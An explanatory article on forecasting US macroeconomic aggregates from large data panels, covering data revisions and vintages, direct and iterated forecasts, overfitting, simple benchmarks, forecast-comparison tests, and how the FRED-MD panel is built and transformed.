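# Forecasting the economy from many data series: FRED-MD, factor models, nowcasting and machine learning as benchmarks

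## The forecasting problem and its basic terms

Macroeconomic forecasting means estimating future values of macroeconomic aggregates, which are figures for a whole economy, such as gross domestic product (GDP), the number of jobs on employers' payrolls or the level of consumer prices. Central banks need these forecasts because a change in interest rates takes many months to affect spending and prices. Finance ministries use the forecasts to project tax revenue, and firms use them to plan hiring and investment.

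The simplest forecasts extrapolate an aggregate from its own past. A richer approach starts from a panel, a table of N series observed over T periods. N is often a hundred or more, and the series range from building permits and factory output to interest rates and share prices. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, trace systematic work on such panels to the late 1990s. All of this work has to deal with figures that statistical agencies publish late and then revise, and with panels that have many series relative to the number of periods.

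### Late figures and revisions

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles US GDP and updates it on a fixed cycle. According to *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA, 2026), it publishes an advance estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, second and third estimates at about 60 and 90 days, an annual update each autumn and a comprehensive update roughly every five years. The best sources, such as tax records and the five-yearly Economic Census, take months or years to arrive, so the agency starts with surveys and estimates the missing data. The largest gaps in the advance estimate are in data for the quarter's third month. BEA (2012) listed data on inventories, trade and consumer spending on services as incomplete, and said it based its assumptions for them partly on past trends.

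From 2000 to 2024, the estimate of real GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the advance and third releases, and later updates changed it further. In *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) compared advance estimates for 1999–2022 with the latest available ones and found a mean absolute revision of 1.21 points in annualised real growth. Upward and downward revisions cancelled out, so adding a constant to the advance figure would not have improved it.

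Fixler and colleagues judge the early estimates reliable, partly because the advance and latest figures for nominal GDP growth agree in sign 97 percent of the time. Such agreement is easy to achieve because nominal growth averaged 4.62 percent and was seldom negative. An amount of 1.21 points is large for someone comparing two forecasting models whose errors differ by a tenth or two of a point.

Payroll employment figures come out sooner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers and publishes its first estimate about three weeks after the period the survey covers, then two more at monthly intervals. Since 2003, the first and third estimates of the monthly change have differed by 51,000 jobs on average, usually because some employers reply late. Response rates are about 55 percent at the first estimate, 91 percent at the second and 93 percent at the third, according to the Cleveland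 Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026).

Once a year BLS also resets the level of employment in March to match unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers. It spreads the correction over the preceding eleven months and re-estimates the seasonal adjustment for the previous five years. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports that the correction lowered employment in March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, compared with an average absolute correction of 0.2 percent over the prior ten years. The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) reports a much smaller preliminary correction for March 2026, a cut of 79,000. Cleveland Fed economists tested the benchmark revisions since 1980 for a lasting change in their pattern and found none, although past revisions contain some information about future ones.

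Data revisions affect how to interpret a forecast miss. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs in November 2026, but the first estimate was a loss of 6,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). An average-sized revision would change that miss of 96,000 jobs by about half. The same release lowered the job figures for the two previous months by 78,000.

### Vintages, the ragged edge and honest tests

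A vintage is the published data as they stood on a given past date. The table below shows BLS's estimates of monthly changes in payrolls, in thousands, for the middle of 2025. Each column is one vintage, with the estimates a forecaster could have downloaded just after that month's release.

| Month measured | July 2025 vintage | August 2025 vintage | September 2025 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 158 | 158 | 158 |
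| May | 144 | 19 | 19 |
| June | 147 | 14 | −13 |
| July | – | 73 | 79 |
| August | – | – | 22 |

The average monthly gain for April to June 2025 was about 150,000 in the July vintage, about 64,000 in the August vintage and about 55,000 in the September vintage. Testing a model on the revised series therefore uses figures for spring 2025 that nobody had in July. To avoid this, researchers use archives of old vintages, such as the Philadelphia Fed's real-time data set and ALFRED, which the St. Louis Fed maintains.

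The last rows of a panel are also uneven, because each series has its own publication delay. Early in December a forecaster typically has interest rates up to the previous day, payrolls for November, consumer prices for October and GDP for the third quarter. Economists call this uneven end the ragged edge. Cutting the panel back to the last complete month would make it rectangular but would discard the newest information. Nowcasting models keep the incomplete rows, often using the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate as each new figure arrives. A nowcast is an estimate of the current or just-ended period made before the official figure is out. GDP forecasters constantly need nowcasts. In mid-April, for example, the first quarter is already over, but its advance estimate is still two weeks away.

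An out-of-sample test makes each forecast using only observations dated before the forecast, as a real forecaster must. For example, in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) forecast January to December 1985 with models chosen and estimated on data through December 1984. They then moved the date forward, re-estimated the models and forecast again. Economists often call this kind of test "pseudo-out-of-sample" because the researcher runs it years later, usually on revised data.

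A real-time test also requires using the data vintage available at each forecast date, including its ragged edge. Chi and colleagues guard carefully against using future observations, but they state that their exercise still omits staggered releases and data revisions. In a real-time test, researchers must also choose which vintage to score the forecast against. The reported change in payrolls for June 2025 was 147,000, 14,000 or −13,000, depending on the vintage.

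### The target and the horizon

The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead that a forecast looks, and h = 0 is the current period. For a monthly aggregate with level Y, such as employment or a price index, the usual target is average annualised growth over the next h months:

target = (1200/h) × ln(Y[t+h] / Y[t])

The natural logarithm of the ratio is close to the proportional change. Dividing by h gives the average monthly change, and multiplying by 1200 (12 months times 100) converts this to a percentage per year. If a price index rises from 200 to 202 in six months, the target is (1200/6) × ln(1.01), or about 1.99 percent a year. For quarterly series, h is in quarters and 400 replaces 1200. Unemployment and interest rates are already percentages, so economists usually forecast their level or their change in percentage points.

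Because log growth rates add up across months, the target equals the simple average of the h monthly growth rates between now and month t+h. A forecast at h = 12 therefore concerns average growth over the coming year. Much of the month-to-month noise averages out, which makes this target easier to forecast than growth in the twelfth month alone.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

There are two ways to reach a horizon beyond one month. Take an autoregression, a model that forecasts a series from its own past values, and let g[t] be annualised growth in month t. An iterated forecast needs only one estimated equation, for the next month:

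g[t+1] = a + b × g[t] + error

The forecaster feeds each prediction back into the equation to obtain the next. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and growth is now 4 percent, the predictions for the next three months are 3, 2.5 and 2.25 percent. The forecast at h = 3 is their average, 2.58 percent.

A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon, with the h-month target itself on the left-hand side:

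(1200/h) × ln(Y[t+h] / Y[t]) = c + d × g[t] + error

If the one-month equation above were exactly right, and the sample were long enough to estimate the coefficients precisely, the direct regression at h = 3 would have c = 1.417 and d = 0.292 and would also forecast 2.58 percent. In practice the iterated and direct forecasts differ because samples are short and models are wrong. Iteration estimates its coefficients more precisely, but an error in the one-month equation compounds with each step. The direct regression is robust to that error, but its estimates are noisier. It also cannot use the most recent predictors in estimation, because their outcomes are not yet known. At the end of December 1984, with h = 12, the newest usable predictor dates from December 1983.

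Marcellino and colleagues compared direct and iterated forecasts of 170 monthly US series, in most cases from 1979 to 2002. The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecasts divided by that of the iterated ones, averaged across series. Values below 1 favour the direct method.

| Series | Past months used | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 | h = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
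| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Outside prices, wages and money, iterated forecasts were as good as direct ones or better on average, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Inflation appears to depend on more than four months of its own past, which would make a four-month model misspecified. With four months of history, direct forecasts reduce mean squared error by up to 13 percent, or root mean squared error by about 7 percent. The gain disappears when both models use twelve months. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann also find, using theory and simulation, that iterated forecasts do best in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may be more accurate when the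 model gets the dynamics wrong.

To iterate a regression on 126 predictors, the forecaster would have to forecast all 126 one month ahead, then two, and so on. The direct regression needs only their current values, which is a good reason to prefer it for large panels despite the loss of precision.

### Why ordinary least squares fails with many predictors

The obvious way to use a panel is to regress the target on every series in it by ordinary least squares (OLS), which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors in the sample. But each coefficient has an estimation error, and all these errors enter the forecast.

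A short calculation gives the cost. Suppose that the target is a linear function of k predictors plus noise with variance σ², that the predictors are random draws from a normal distribution, and that the forecaster has T independent observations. The error in a new forecast has two parts, the new noise and the effect of the misestimated coefficients. The noise contributes σ². Given the sample's predictor matrix X, the estimated coefficients have covariance σ²(X′X)⁻¹. Averaged over normal samples, this contributes σ² × k/(T − k − 1) to the squared forecast error, so that

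expected squared forecast error = σ² × (1 + k/(T − k − 1))

FRED-MD, a public monthly panel of US data, has roughly 126 series. With k = 126 and twenty years of monthly data (T = 240), the fraction is 126/113 and the expected squared error is about 2.1 times the noise variance. More than half of that error comes from estimating the coefficients. With fifty years of data (T = 600), the fraction falls to 126/473 and the expected squared error to about 1.27 times the noise variance.

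The average squared residual inside the sample, by contrast, is σ² × (1 − k/T), which is only 0.475 times the noise variance at T = 240. A forecaster who trusted that number would underestimate future squared errors by a factor of more than four. The regression has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted past noise along with the signal.

OLS is worth using only if the predictors are informative enough for it to beat a forecast that ignores the panel and always predicts the target's true mean. At T = 240, OLS has the smaller expected error only if the 126 predictors together explain more than 53 percent of the target's variance, which is a very demanding requirement for growth in output or employment a year ahead. At T = 600, the threshold is 21 percent.

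Actual panels do not meet the calculation's assumptions. Monthly observations are not independent of one another, and relations between series drift over fifty years, so the older half of a long sample may describe a different economy. Adding last month's value of each series would raise k to 252, above the 240 observations, so OLS would have no unique solution.

Macroeconomists call this situation "big data". Chi and colleagues define the term as model complexity that is high relative to the number of observations, whereas in most other fields it suggests millions of records. A US monthly series that starts in 1959 has only about 800 observations by the end of 2026, and researchers cannot collect more for that period.

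One response is to summarise the panel by a few factors, unobserved series that capture the movement many columns share, and to regress the target on those. With five factors and T = 240, the same formula gives a multiple of 1.02, provided that the factors capture the information in the panel that helps predict the target. Another response, shrinkage, keeps every series and pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero, which adds some bias but greatly reduces noise. A more recent approach uses decision trees or neural networks to estimate a non-linear rule, in case the economy behaves differently when, say, credit is tight. This flexibility adds to the already high risk of overfitting, so these methods also need shrinkage or a similar restraint, and forecasters have to use out-of-sample performance to choose how much.

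## Choosing a simple benchmark and scoring forecasts against it

A forecast built from a hundred series is worth making only if it has smaller errors than a simple forecast made in a spreadsheet. Researchers therefore report a model's accuracy relative to a simple benchmark, and the choice of benchmark often determines whether the model looks useful.

### Forecasts from a series' own past

Let π[t] be annualised inflation in quarter t. Suppose inflation in the last four quarters was 2, 3, 2 and 5 percent, and averaged 3.5 percent over the whole sample. The table uses these invented figures to show how six simple rules forecast average inflation over the next four quarters.

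| Rule | Formula | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | average of all past π | 3.50 |
| Random walk, or no change | π[t] | 5.00 |
| AR(1), iterated | π[t+1] = 1.4 + 0.6 × π[t], and so on | 3.99 |
| Atkeson–Ohanian | (π[t] + π[t−1] + π[t−2] + π[t−3]) / 4 | 3.00 |
| Unobserved components | current estimate of the trend | 3.31 |
| Equal-weight average | mean of the five forecasts above | 3.76 |

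The historical mean suits a series that returns quickly to a stable average, such as GDP growth, while the no-change rule suits one that wanders, such as an interest rate. An AR(1) lies between the two and remains a common benchmark. For example, *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) uses it to judge a pretrained neural network.

An AR(p) uses p past values. Extra lags always improve the fit inside the sample, so forecasters choose p with an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each coefficient. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

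BIC = ln(SSR/T) + (p + 1) × ln(T)/T

where SSR is the sum of squared residuals, and the forecaster picks the p that gives the lowest value. The Akaike criterion (AIC) replaces ln(T) with 2. With T = 240, BIC accepts another lag only if it cuts the SSR by about 2.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for AIC, so BIC tends to choose shorter models.

The unobserved-components model comes from Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* It splits inflation into a slow-moving trend and noise that lasts one quarter:

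π[t] = trend[t] + noise[t]

trend[t] = trend[t−1] + shock[t]

Future noise and shocks are unpredictable, so the forecast for every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. If the variances of the noise and the shocks are constant, the forecaster can update that estimate with one line of arithmetic:

estimate[t] = (1 − θ) × π[t] + θ × estimate[t−1]

The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and is large when noise dominates. The table uses θ = 0.65 and a previous estimate of 2.4 percent, which gives a forecast of 0.35 × 5 + 0.65 × 2.4 = 3.31 percent. With θ = 0.25 the forecast would be 4.35 percent. Stock and Watson estimate θ at 0.28 for 1960–1983 and 0.66 for 1984–2004. Because θ changed so much, their full model, called UC-SV (unobserved components with stochastic volatility), lets both variances drift, with the logarithm of each following a random walk. Estimating this model requires simulation.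 Re-estimating θ each quarter on the latest ten years of data is a simpler substitute.

### Why inflation is hard to forecast

For decades economists forecast inflation with the Phillips curve, a relation in which low unemployment pushes inflation up. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared such forecasts with the rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. None of the Phillips curve forecasts was more accurate than this rule over the preceding fifteen years, and they were no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

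Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, reports that for 1984–1999 the naive rule was 88 percent more accurate than a textbook Phillips curve, presumably meaning that the curve's errors were 88 percent larger. The rule was at least 4 percent more accurate than a version of the curve that used an index of 85 activity indicators, and about as accurate as a version that added past values of unemployment and inflation. The comparison with the index version is more troubling for anyone building a panel, because the index already summarised many series.

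Stock and Watson repeated the exercise on inflation in the GDP price index over two periods. The table gives mean squared errors relative to an autoregression with lags chosen by AIC. The forecast horizon, h, is in quarters.

| Forecast | 1970–83, h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 8 | 1984–2004, h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkeson–Ohanian rule | 1.95 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
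| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| Trend and noise, θ from last ten years | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| UC-SV | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The Phillips curve helped forecasts before 1984 and hurt them afterwards at horizons of a year or more. But in the later period its root mean squared error (RMSE) at h = 4 was only about 29 percent above the naive rule's, compared with 88 percent for the textbook version. The naive rule also had limits. It did badly one quarter ahead in both periods and had no advantage at any horizon before 1984.

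The values of θ explain this pattern. With θ = 0.65, the trend estimate puts weights of 35, 23, 15 and 10 percent on the latest four quarters, roughly similar to the Atkeson–Ohanian rule's 25 percent on each. With θ = 0.25, the latest quarter should get 75 percent of the weight, so the rule gives too much weight to older data. UC-SV does well in both periods because it adapts, but its results look slightly better than they should because Stock and Watson set the parameter that governs how fast the variances drift after seeing the full sample.

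Inflation also became easier to forecast in absolute terms. The autoregression's RMSE at h = 4 fell from 1.89 to 0.62 percentage points. The standard deviation of the trend shocks fell from 0.91 to 0.26 points, while the standard deviation of the noise hardly changed. Lasting changes in inflation were therefore smaller, which left less for a predictor to explain. Unemployment and output also varied less after 1984.

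Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, ran a contest among a large set of methods and found that judgmental survey forecasts beat models, often by a wide margin. A very simple forecast was competitive with the surveys. It starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and glides to the survey's long-run forecast. With a straight-line path over H quarters, the forecast for quarter t+h is

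nowcast + (h/H) × (long-run forecast − nowcast)

If the nowcast is 4 percent, the long-run forecast is 2 percent and H = 8, the forecast falls by 0.25 percentage points each quarter. This path corrects two weaknesses of an ordinary autoregression. The autoregression starts from last quarter's figure, although much is already known about the current quarter, and it returns to a fixed mean whose sample may include the high inflation of the 1970s. A model with a hundred predictors may beat an AR(1) only because it corrects one of these weaknesses.

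### Surveys, staff forecasts and averages

Professional forecasters are harder to beat than any autoregression, at least for inflation. *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2006) found that surveys forecast inflation better than the alternatives. The usual US source is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Philadelphia Fed conducts every quarter. Its respondents answer in the middle of the quarter, when they know the advance GDP estimate for the previous quarter and usually also interest rates and labour-market figures for the current quarter's first month.

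Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, scored the survey's forecasts for 1985–2007 against benchmarks estimated on the data vintages available at the time. For inflation in the output price index, the survey clearly beat both autoregressions and the no-change rule at short horizons. At longer horizons it kept its lead over the autoregressions but lost most of its lead over the no-change rule. For ten-year Treasury yields at the longest horizons, the no-change rule did as well as the survey. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* extends these comparisons and supplies the forecasts and outcomes as data files, so a researcher can easily add the survey to a test.

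One weakness of survey averages is that forecasters update slowly. *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* (2026) models this rigidity, which rises from near zero for estimates of past inflation to 0.81 for forecasts more than two quarters ahead. Correcting for it halved the mean squared error of the SPF averages in a pseudo-real-time test.

Federal Reserve staff prepare forecasts before each policy meeting, in a document once called the Greenbook and now the Tealbook. The Fed releases them only after several years, so they can be used for historical tests but not current ones. Their reputation is stronger than their recent record. Clement reports that the staff's inflation errors were 1.01 times the naive rule's for 1984–1996. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared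 318 staff forecasts of consumer price inflation from 1980 to 2019 with Blue Chip, a consensus of private forecasters. The mean squared error over the next four quarters was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for Blue Chip, even though the staff often had a few more days of data. The staff forecasts were more accurate early in the sample, but Blue Chip was more accurate from the early 2000s.

An equal-weight average of the two had a mean squared error of 1.54, lower than either. If two forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has error variance

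σ² × (1 + ρ)/2

The gain from averaging is large when the forecasts' errors are unrelated and shrinks to zero as they become identical. The three mean squared errors imply a correlation of about 0.92 between staff and Blue Chip errors, which is why averaging helped so little. Equal weights also spare the forecaster from having to estimate weights. An average of the simple rules above is an easy benchmark to compute, and it protects against choosing the one rule that happens to fail in the test period.

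### Measuring a gain and testing it

Scoring starts with the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. The table gives invented one-quarter-ahead errors for a benchmark and a model. The last column, d, is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, so a positive value means the model's forecast was closer to the outcome.

| Quarter | Benchmark error | Model error | d |
|---|---|---|---|
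| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.44 |

The mean squared error (MSE) is 1.72 for the benchmark and 1.27 for the model, a ratio of 0.74. Taking square roots gives RMSEs of 1.31 and 1.13 and a relative RMSE of 0.86. A paper could therefore report a gain of 26 percent using MSE or 14 percent using RMSE from the same errors. Squaring the relative RMSE gives the relative MSE. A relative RMSE of 0.971, for example, is a relative MSE of 0.943, so a 2.9 percent cut in RMSE is a 5.7 percent cut in MSE.

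The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average of d is further from zero than chance would explain. Here the average is 0.445 and the standard deviation of d is 0.814, so the standard error is 0.814/√8 = 0.288 and the test statistic is 0.445/0.288 = 1.55. With eight observations, the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level is 2.36. The p-value is about 0.17, so the 14 percent reduction in RMSE could easily be luck. Quarters 2 and 6 account for 90 percent of the total gain.

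The calculation of the standard error changes at longer horizons. Four-quarter-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters overlap in three of their four quarters, so their errors are correlated and the sample contains less information than its length suggests. To correct for this, add the covariances between d and its own lagged values to the variance, with weights that decline as the lag grows. Stark includes lags up to the forecast horizon plus four.

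A second complication arises when the larger model nests the benchmark, meaning that setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero yields the benchmark. For example, an AR(1) with added factors nests the AR(1). If the extra predictors are useless, the two models have identical errors once the sample is long enough to estimate every coefficient exactly. Then d and its variance are both zero, and the usual normal distribution no longer describes the test statistic. The econometricians Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived the correct distributions for this case.

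In a finite sample the larger model also pays for estimating coefficients that should be zero, so its expected MSE is above the benchmark's. Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction that adds back the squared gap between the two forecasts:

adjusted d = d + (benchmark forecast − model forecast)²

In the example this raises the average from 0.445 to 0.525 and the statistic from 1.55 to 1.66. That just exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5 percent critical value for a large sample, but eight observations are far too few to rely on that threshold. The adjusted test measures whether the extra predictors would improve the forecast if there were unlimited data to estimate their coefficients, so a model can pass it and still forecast worse than the benchmark. Someone using the forecast should give more weight to the unadjusted MSE.

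MSE ratios computed from real samples are very uncertain. Stock and Watson estimated the ratios' standard errors by simulating 5,000 artificial histories from their estimated model. For four-quarter forecasts over 1984–2004, the Atkeson–Ohanian rule had a ratio of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.18, so two decades of data were not enough to show that the rule was better than an autoregression.

Testing many models makes lucky results almost certain. *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025) tests about 60 models on four inflation series at 12 horizons, making roughly 2,900 comparisons with the benchmark. At the paper's 10 percent significance level, about 290 would look significant even if no model truly differed from the benchmark, and roughly half of those would look like improvements. The paper's appendix adds procedures designed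 for comparing many models, including the Model Confidence Set, which keeps every model that is statistically indistinguishable from the best. Another safeguard is to choose the model on the earlier part of the test period and report its score only on the later part.

### Which release counts as the actual

The choice of data vintage for scoring can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose one predicted 130,000 new US jobs for June 2025 and the other predicted 30,000. They missed the first estimate of 147,000 by 17,000 and 117,000 respectively, but missed the revised figure of 14,000, published a month later, by 116,000 and 16,000.

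For GDP the effect persists across many quarters. Stark scored the SPF's forecasts of current-quarter growth against successive releases:

| Value used as the actual | RMSE, real GDP growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 |

The BEA has already published its third estimate by the time of the second row. For inflation in the output price index, the RMSE stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 whichever release Stark used. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a review of central-bank practice, also treats revisions as a serious problem for GDP growth and a much smaller one for inflation.

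Data revisions change relative scores less than absolute ones, but they still change them. Revisions that nobody could foresee add the same noise to every forecaster's errors, which moves the ratio towards 1. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 1.40 on the first release and the benchmark has 1.75, so the relative RMSE is 0.80. If later revisions raise the model's RMSE to 1.87 and add equally to the benchmark's MSE, the benchmark's RMSE becomes 2.14 and the ratio 0.87. Stark found this pattern for GDP, where the survey's lead over the autoregressions was nearly 20 percent on the first release but shrank considerably on later ones.

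Which data release to score forecasts against depends on who uses them. A bond trader needs to predict the first release, because markets react to it. A central bank cares more about what the economy did, which later figures should measure better. But the newest vintage is a poor default, since comprehensive updates may change definitions in ways no past forecaster could have anticipated. Careful researchers state which release they use and, for GDP and employment, also report scores against at least one alternative.

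### Scoring a range of outcomes

Policymakers often want to know how bad things could get, and a single number cannot tell them. A density forecast gives the whole distribution, usually as a set of quantiles. The 10 percent quantile, for instance, is a value that the outcome should fall below one time in ten. To score a forecast q of the quantile τ against an outcome y, researchers use the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss:

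loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose the forecast 10 percent quantile of GDP growth is −1 percent. If growth turns out to be 2 percent, the loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If it is −3 percent, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Because the loss penalizes outcomes below the forecast more heavily, −1 percent is a sensible forecast only if such outcomes are rare. For the median forecast (τ = 0.5), the loss is half the absolute error. Chi and colleagues point out that large misses affect this score less than they affect the MSE. Carriero and colleagues add up the loss over nine quantiles, from 10 to 90 percent, when they train their model.

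Density forecasts need a benchmark as well. An easy one is a normal distribution centered on a simple point forecast, with that forecast's past RMSE as the standard deviation. If the RMSE is 1.40 points, the 80 percent interval extends about 1.8 points on either side of the forecast. Dividing the model's average loss by the benchmark's gives a ratio that can be read like a relative RMSE.

### How a weak benchmark shows itself

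A large gain over the no-change rule says little when the target has a stable mean and weak persistence. Suppose that growth follows an AR(1) with coefficient b and variance σ². One period ahead, the expected squared errors are

- no change: 2σ² × (1 − b)
- historical mean: σ²
- AR(1): σ² × (1 − b²)

With b = 0.3, these come to 1.4, 1 and 0.91 times σ². The historical mean, which uses no current information, has a relative RMSE of 0.85 against no change, and the AR(1) has 0.81. A complicated model could therefore report a gain of nearly 20 percent over no change while forecasting no better than an AR(1). In Stark's results for GDP growth, the survey beat no change by 20 to 30 percent at every horizon, but beyond the current quarter its relative RMSE against the autoregressions was close to 1. The historical mean's score is therefore worth computing in any test of growth forecasts. If the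 published benchmark is less accurate than the mean, the reported gains need recalculating.

A benchmark can also be weak because it has older data than the model. The SPF beat quarterly autoregressions for unemployment by roughly 25 to 40 percent. Much of that lead disappeared when Stark gave the autoregression the monthly unemployment figures that survey respondents had already seen. A nowcasting model that uses this month's data should be compared with a benchmark that has the same data.

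Small choices in estimating an autoregression affect how accurate it is as a benchmark. When Stock and Watson estimated their direct autoregression on the latest ten years instead of all the data since 1960, its MSE for 1984–2004 rose by 17 percent at the four-quarter horizon. A model as accurate as the full-sample version would have an RMSE 8 percent lower than the ten-year version's.

To guard against this problem, Berben and colleagues tried random walks, random walks with drift and autoregressions, and kept the rule that was most often best. But that rule had the lowest RMSE in only 23 of 48 combinations of series and horizon, so a different simple rule would have been a more demanding benchmark in the other 25. Their machine-learning models cut RMSE by as much as 48 percent against the chosen benchmark, but showed little consistent advantage over the Dutch central bank's own published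 inflation forecasts.

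## Building the data panel with FRED-MD

Many researchers who forecast US aggregates start from FRED-MD, a free file of monthly series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis updates every month. The file saves them most of the collecting, but they still have to transform and clean the series and choose which vintage to use.

### From licensed panels to a free file

In *FRED-MD*, McCracken and Ng (2015) trace such panels to 1996, when James Stock and Mark Watson collected 76 monthly series to study whether economic relations were stable over time. Stock and Watson wanted to include the main aggregates, leading indicators and series with varied behaviour. Each series had to be defined consistently over time or be fixable with a simple splice. Their later panels were larger, with 215 series in 1998 and 132 in a 2005 version that many others reused.

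The data came mostly from commercial databases. The licence for the 2005 panel's main source barred users from redistributing the data, although journals increasingly required authors to post theirs. Updating the panel was also laborious. Extending it by just 24 months, from the end of 2011 to the end of 2013, meant dealing with renamed series, housing data that now started later, orders and inventories with a new base, and exchange rates with new trade weights. Two researchers who began with the same raw data could end up with different panels, so differences in their results might come entirely from the panels rather than the models.

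Michael McCracken of the St. Louis Fed and Serena Ng of Columbia University built FRED-MD to remove these obstacles. Its data come from FRED, the bank's public database, and begin in January 1959. The bank's data staff handle discontinued series and changed definitions. Factors from FRED-MD forecast about as well as factors from the licensed panels.

### What the file contains

According to *FRED-MD*, a documentation page for the Python package macroforecast, the April 2026 vintage has 126 series and covers 807 months, ending in March 2026. The series fall into eight groups.

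| Group | Series | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | industrial production, real personal income |
| Labour market | 31 | payrolls, unemployment rate, weekly hours |
| Housing | 10 | housing starts and permits by region |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 | retail sales, durable goods orders |
| Money and credit | 13 | M2 money stock, business loans |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | federal funds rate, Treasury yields |
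| Prices | 20 | consumer and producer prices, oil |
| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500, volatility index |

Many of these series overlap. Ten of the 20 price series are versions of the consumer price index (CPI), including all items less food, all items less shelter and all items less medical care. The panel therefore contains far less information than 126 unrelated series would. A method that weights every series equally also gives more influence to the groups with the most series.

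In the first version, 19 series differed from the raw data in FRED. Several of these adjustments were splices, needed because a change in the official industry classification had left long gaps in the data on orders, sales and inventories. A multiplicative splice rescales the old series to meet the new one. If the old series stands at 80 in the month when the new one starts at 100, multiplying the whole old series by 1.25 joins the two and leaves the old growth rates unchanged. McCracken and Ng also joined two oil price series and extended four exchange rates back to 1959 using the Federal Reserve's historical tables. Splicing does not remove changes in the economy itself. Most countries had fixed exchange rates before 1971, so the extended exchange rate series contain little information for the 1960s.

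The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* lists the changes that reduced the panel from 134 series to 126. A stock-market volatility index was added in September 2015. Seven series from the Institute for Supply Management's survey of manufacturers were removed in June 2016, after the institute asked FRED to remove them. A discontinued measure of the money stock was dropped in August 2021, and the S&P industrial share index in April 2024. The survey series were the most serious loss, because they come out very soon after the month ends and three of them were among the ten series most closely related to the panel's first factor.

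FRED-MD omits GDP because GDP is a quarterly figure. Its companion file, FRED-QD, covers GDP and the rest of the national accounts, along with household and business balance sheets. McCracken and Ng (2021) describe 248 quarterly series from 1959 onwards in *FRED-QD*, some of them quarterly averages of monthly data. As of April 2026, the file had 245 series, according to macroforecast's *FRED-QD* (2026).

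### Downloading and transforming the series

The first step is to download a dated file, such as the one for April 2026, and keep a copy. The file at the "current" link changes each month, so nobody can use that link to reproduce a result later. The first row below the header gives each series' transformation code, and the rows below that give the series in their original units.

Most of the raw series trend upwards, and two trending series look closely related even when neither helps to predict the other. Each code is therefore meant to make a series stationary, meaning its mean and variance stay roughly steady over time. In the table, x[t] is the value in month t. The third column shows the number of series with each code in the April 2026 vintage.

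| Code | Formula | Series | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x[t] | 11 | interest-rate spreads |
| 2 | x[t] − x[t−1] | 19 | unemployment rate |
| 3 | (x[t] − x[t−1]) − (x[t−1] − x[t−2]) | 0 | none |
| 4 | ln x[t] | 10 | housing starts |
| 5 | ln x[t] − ln x[t−1] | 52 | industrial production |
| 6 | (ln x[t] − ln x[t−1]) − (ln x[t−1] − ln x[t−2]) | 33 | consumer prices |
| 7 | (x[t]/x[t−1] − 1) − (x[t−1]/x[t−2] − 1) | 1 | non-borrowed bank reserves |

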